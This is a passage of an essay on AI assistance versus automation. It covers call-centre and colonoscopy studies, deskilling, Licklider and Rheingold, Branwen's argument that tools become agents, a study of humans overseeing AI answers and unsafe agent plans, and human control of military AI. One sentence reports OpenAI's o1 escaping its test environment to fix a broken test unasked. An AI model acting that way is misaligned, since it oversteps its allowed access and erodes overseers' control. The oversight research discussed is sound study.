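The best-known workplace evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied a company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies while agents dealt with customers. The study compared agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. Across 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better answers, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

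The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so it passed some of their know-how to beginners. This augmented the beginners, but it also codified the best agents' knowledge, which is the second step of the Turing Trap. The number of agents the company will need depends on the number of customer problems as well as the 15% gain. If the number of problems stayed the same, 87 agents could do the work that 100 did before.

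Some evidence about hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study that tracked employment by age and occupation in records from the payroll company ADP. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was stable or grew where they mostly use it to augment their own work.

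This fits Brynjolfsson's argument, but the study is observational. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could also have reduced junior hiring. The Stanford researchers compared workers within the same firm, which rules out causes that affect all of a firm's staff equally, but not a downturn that mainly affects junior programmers.

The study's division between automation and augmentation comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. A model sorts conversations into five patterns. Two count as automation because the user hands over a whole task or only reports back errors until the result works. The other three count as augmentation because the user refines work with Claude, asks for an explanation, or asks Claude to check something. In the first report, from February 2025, augmentation led by 57% to 43%. Automation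 was slightly ahead in September 2025, by 49% to 47%, and augmentation led again in January 2026, by 52% to 45%.

These figures describe how a user shares a task with Claude and leave out everyone else. A lawyer who refines a contract with Claude over ten messages counts as augmented, even if a junior colleague used to write the first draft. The Index would also have classified Licklider's graphs as augmentation, without counting the assistant.

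### Skill with and without the tool

A person who works better with a machine may have learned something, or may only be following the machine. One way to find out is to see how they work without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could check this because the call-centre assistant they studied sometimes stopped working. During these outages, agents who had used it still resolved issues faster than they did before they had it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions.

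Experienced doctors in a Polish study did worse without AI after their centres began using it than they had before. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four centres, in the three months before and the three months after they introduced a system for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of about a fifth. Patients were not assigned at random, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the fall.

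The two tools may have had different effects because of what they showed their users. A call-centre agent sees a complete answer and can remember it for the next customer, while a doctor whose screen marks a growth gets less practice at searching for growths and may learn little from the mark.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends this worry from individuals to whole occupations. It argues that AI first reduces the need for beginners by making workers who do routine tasks more productive. AI then learns from experienced workers' judgement and reduces the need for them too. But people acquire such judgement by practising without help when something is at stake, and AI takes away that practice. The paper's only measured case is an online forum that went quiet within three years after a model trained on it was released. This is thin evidence for a claim about all skilled work.

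In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (2025), Advait Sarkar proposes designing AI tools so that people still practise thinking. He cites a randomised experiment in secondary schools in which pupils who relied on a language model alone understood and remembered less of what they read. He also cites a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, especially if they trusted it and doubted themselves.

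A prototype from Sarkar's team helps a fictional employee, Clara, write a proposal about packaging. She reads the important parts of a report herself and builds an outline by hand, and the program drafts text from it. As she works, it shows her "provocations", short comments that raise a counterargument or point out a fallacy. Sarkar thinks a provocation has worked if Clara understands her subject well enough to reject it with confidence. The prototype has no chat box because he wants the computer to help her without imitating a person.

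Sarkar claims that such tools can restore critical thinking and reverse a loss of creativity. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because provocations led to a wider range of results in the study he cites, but the difference was not statistically significant. He also gives no evidence on whether people who use the tool for months think better when they work without it afterward, which the Polish study measured for doctors.

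Sarkar also asks why anyone should protect human thinking if AI comes to think better. He answers that people may have strengths nobody has yet recognised, and that thinking well is essential to human agency and flourishing. Progress in AI could disprove the first reason, but the second would apply even if Clara's employer could get a better proposal without her.

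## Whether machines that assist people keep people in control

Sarkar's fictional employee decides what her proposal should argue and when it is good enough to send. Someone who forwards a machine's finished proposal has much less say over it. The writers who wanted machines to extend the mind suggest a general argument along these lines, although neither Licklider nor Rheingold sets it out step by step:

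1. A machine that assists someone leaves that person to set the goals and judge the result.
2. Whoever sets the goals and judges the result controls the outcome.
3. So people will stay in control if engineers build assistants and not independent machines.

The argument holds for a pocket calculator, but it is weaker for a machine that gives advice and weaker still for one that acts.

### What Licklider left to people

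Licklider imagined a partnership in which people would make "approximate and fallible, but leading, contributions". They would set the goals, judge the results and take over in very improbable situations. He considered taking over in such situations one of an operator's most important jobs because so many improbable things can happen. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data and display the results.

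Licklider wrote that people would set the goals and supply the motivations "at least in the early years", but he put no time limit on their role as judges. He may not have intended the difference. Read literally, though, his words mean that machines might one day choose the goals while people went on judging the results.

Licklider gave some of the judging to the computer, which would make "elementary evaluations" of suggested courses of action when it had enough basis for a statistical analysis. SAGE, the American air-defence system, already suggested courses of action to its operators. Licklider thought it would be hard to separate the computer's contribution from the operator's when a suggestion agreed with the operator's intuition. The operator makes the final decision in that case, but nobody can tell whether he would have rejected a bad suggestion.

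### Too much weight

Rheingold thought the clearest danger of medical expert systems was that users often give a program's advice "too much weight" just because a machine produced it, even though the builders knew that their programs were fallible. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over one's own correct judgement. The explanations that expert systems gave were some protection, since a doctor could check them for flaws.

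*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out that explanations can also make people accept a wrong recommendation. In the study, 416 people recruited online answered 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in supervising AI, such as whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted. In one condition, people had no help. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but no sign of which one Sonnet preferred. In a third, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

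| Share of correct answers | No help | Candidates from Sonnet | Parts from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Detailed plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, but people with help did much worse on the questions the model got wrong, where a supervisor is most needed. The researchers describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

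People who saw Sonnet's candidate answers didn't know which was its first choice, so simple deference doesn't explain their choices well. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about emotional intelligence. Random picking would have done better. Perhaps the wrong answers came with more convincing rationales. People kept the final choice, but the machine had supplied the options and the reasons for them.

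### From tools to agents

People may also give up the final choice because keeping it puts them at too great a disadvantage. The writer Gwern Branwen argued this in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed making AI safe by modeling it on Google Maps. On Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best by some measure, but the tool then displays its calculation, while the agent carries out the action. A person using a tool reviews each suggestion and can ignore it.

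Branwen thought this arrangement would not survive competition, because the person is slow. As the machine gets faster, the person's check takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a machine needs 90 minutes for a job and a person needs 10 to check it. Leaving out the check saves a tenth of the time. If a better machine does the job in 9 minutes, the check takes up more than half of the total, and a firm that leaves it out can do more than twice as many jobs. Branwen's own example is high-frequency trading, where no profitable firm can have many people in the loop, so losses can mount before anyone understands what went wrong.

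He also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. Choices about which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next are all actions, and a system that chooses well learns faster. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

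The commercial half of this prediction has come true. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are deliberately building agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. The site campaigns against building superhuman AI, but its opponents would probably not dispute this point. The page also describes how OpenAI's o1 model once escaped its test environment to get a broken test working, which nobody had asked it to do.

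The claim about intelligence is harder to assess. Large language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing any actions. In a later addition to his essay, Branwen writes that the idea of a tool with a dangerous planner inside it had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a model trained only on prediction, could imitate agents. The same language model can now answer questions or, when engineers connect it to software that carries out its answers, take actions, so companies did not have to choose between a clever tool and a clever agent.

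But an agent doesn't necessarily take the goal or the final judgement away from its user. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program has set the goal and can test the repaired program. The user no longer approves the steps in between, though, and might have refused some of them. Licklider's partner was also more than a tool. So the first step of the argument can remain true of agents, but it guarantees less control, because a user who reviews one result has much less influence than one who reviews a hundred steps. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the change.

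### Judging work that is beyond the judge

The second step of the argument, that whoever sets the goals and judges the result controls the outcome, is doubtful when the work is too difficult for that person to judge. In the story Rheingold uses to introduce MYCIN, neither the small-town doctor nor the pathologist has seen anything like the comatose girl's symptoms before. They set the goal of saving her and decide which drug to give, but they can't tell whether the program's shortlist of three organisms is good. A further laboratory test that picks out one of the three helps them because they can read its result for themselves.

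People can sometimes check work they could not have done, but most work has no equivalent of the proof-checking programs used in mathematics. These programs can confirm every step of a proof that no person has followed, although somebody still has to make sure that the proof establishes the intended theorem.

A common reply is that engineers can augment the overseer too. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a way to do this called iterated amplification. A person breaks a question that is too hard into easier ones, passes these to copies of an AI model, and combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer by itself. In the next round, the person can use the improved model to take on harder questions. No one has to judge a whole answer that is beyond them. The method works only if hard questions can be divided into parts that people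 can handle and small mistakes don't build up from one round to the next.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, tests simpler kinds of help for the overseer. Without any help, people and Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. On the questions that the researchers had held back for testing, choosing perfectly between Sonnet and a second AI model, Gemini, would have reached 74.9%, compared with at least 78.1% for people paired with either model.

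Help from the AI reduced this advantage. When people could see Sonnet's candidates, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on only about 7% of the questions, which lowers the ceiling to about 72%.

The researchers also found no reliable way to choose between the person's answer and the model's. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, and person and model. Even when they used the rule that had done best on the test questions for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the model. Confidence was only a rough guide. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's about 68%. Agreement among the people was higher for the right one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

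Several features of the study limit what follows from it:

- The researchers deliberately chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so people may have less to add on work that models do well.
- They tested each kind of help with only one model, so nobody can say whether the method or the model made the difference.
- The assistants could not search the web, although the models could when they answered two of the datasets alone. This may be part of the reason why people with Sonnet's candidates did 26 points worse than unaided people on one of the two.
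- Dividing a task into parts comes closest to Christiano's idea, but on one dataset Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

Amplification is meant for models far beyond human ability, and the study included none. But the experiment does show that the help would first have to make the model's errors easier to see, because otherwise it isn't useful to an overseer. The researchers suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the model's, or showing them evidence without the model's verdict. In Rheingold's story, the laboratory test gave the doctors this kind of evidence.

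### Whose aims an assistant serves

Even if an assistant leaves its user fully in control, people in general may not be. Rheingold's list of expert systems includes TATR, which helped the US Air Force plan attacks on enemy airbases. The officers who used it set the goals and could reject its plans, but the people at the airbases had no say, and a better assistant would have made their position worse.

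Augmentation may also reach people unequally. If a tool multiplies what its users can do, it also multiplies the differences between them, and people without it fall further behind. Rheingold encountered this problem on The Source, an online service of the early 1980s that charged $100 to join and then between $7 and $22 an hour. He read part of the first chapter of an electronic serial there before he realised how much he was spending. He expected prices to fall as more people joined. He also thought medical programs might cost so little per patient that they could help people who would never see a specialist.

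Rheingold also thought that a population with cheap, powerful computers and access to "self-organizing distributed networks" would have a potentially powerful defence against centralised technological tyranny. On this view, control depends on who owns and runs the machines as well as on how they are designed. Someone who consults a chatbot on a company's servers has an assistant but doesn't own or run the machine, and in that respect is closer to a person at a 1960s mainframe terminal.

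### Decisions that people should keep

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and critic of AI, had an objection that would apply even if everyone had an equally good assistant. Rheingold reports that Weizenbaum thought computers embody the most machine-like part of human nature, and that it is a terrible mistake to believe all human problems are computable. He feared that a "tyranny of instrumental reasoning" could lead to atrocities. In a 1983 interview that Rheingold quotes, Weizenbaum called it "simply absurd" to think anyone could capture the essence of a wise teacher by observing her. Barr, who had worked on teaching programs, did not feel that he himself was deluded, but he agreed about the ethical danger and wasn't sure people were prepared for the decisions such power would bring.

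If Weizenbaum was right, people can lose control of a decision even when they make the final choice. Someone who uses a program to rank job applicants, for example, has already accepted that the program measures what matters about them. Better machines could weaken the part of Weizenbaum's objection that concerns what machines can do. But one might also hold that some decisions, such as a prison sentence, should stay with people however well a machine performs, because the person affected is owed a decision by someone who can answer for it.

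At the end of *Tools for Thought*, Rheingold writes that people must decide which tasks "ought and ought not to be trusted" to humans or to machines, and whether computers will be "our masters, our servants, or our partners". He adds that they must make some of these decisions soon, while the technology is young, and that as many citizens as possible must take part, "not just the experts". He doesn't claim that building machines to assist people will settle these questions.

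Rheingold also listed nuclear weapons delivery among the uses of computers that people had only begun to debate. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The White House described the agreement in a statement, citing the need for "human control" over any such decision.

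The agreement two years later was broader and vaguer. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that, by China's account, Xi told President Donald Trump in September 2026 that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

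The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an agreement on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A decision to fire on a single vehicle is a military decision but perhaps not a major military action. The 2024 agreement was recorded in a White House statement, whereas this account of the new one comes from Bessent's television remarks. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work.

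A person can also be involved in a decision without controlling it, like an officer who approves a new target every few seconds. Branwen saw signs that operational pressure was turning the people who oversaw American drones into rubber stamps. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, but Branwen expected competition to push people out of such decisions. Rheingold wanted citizens to share in deciding what to entrust to machines, but here two presidents decided, and a cabinet member described the result in an interview.
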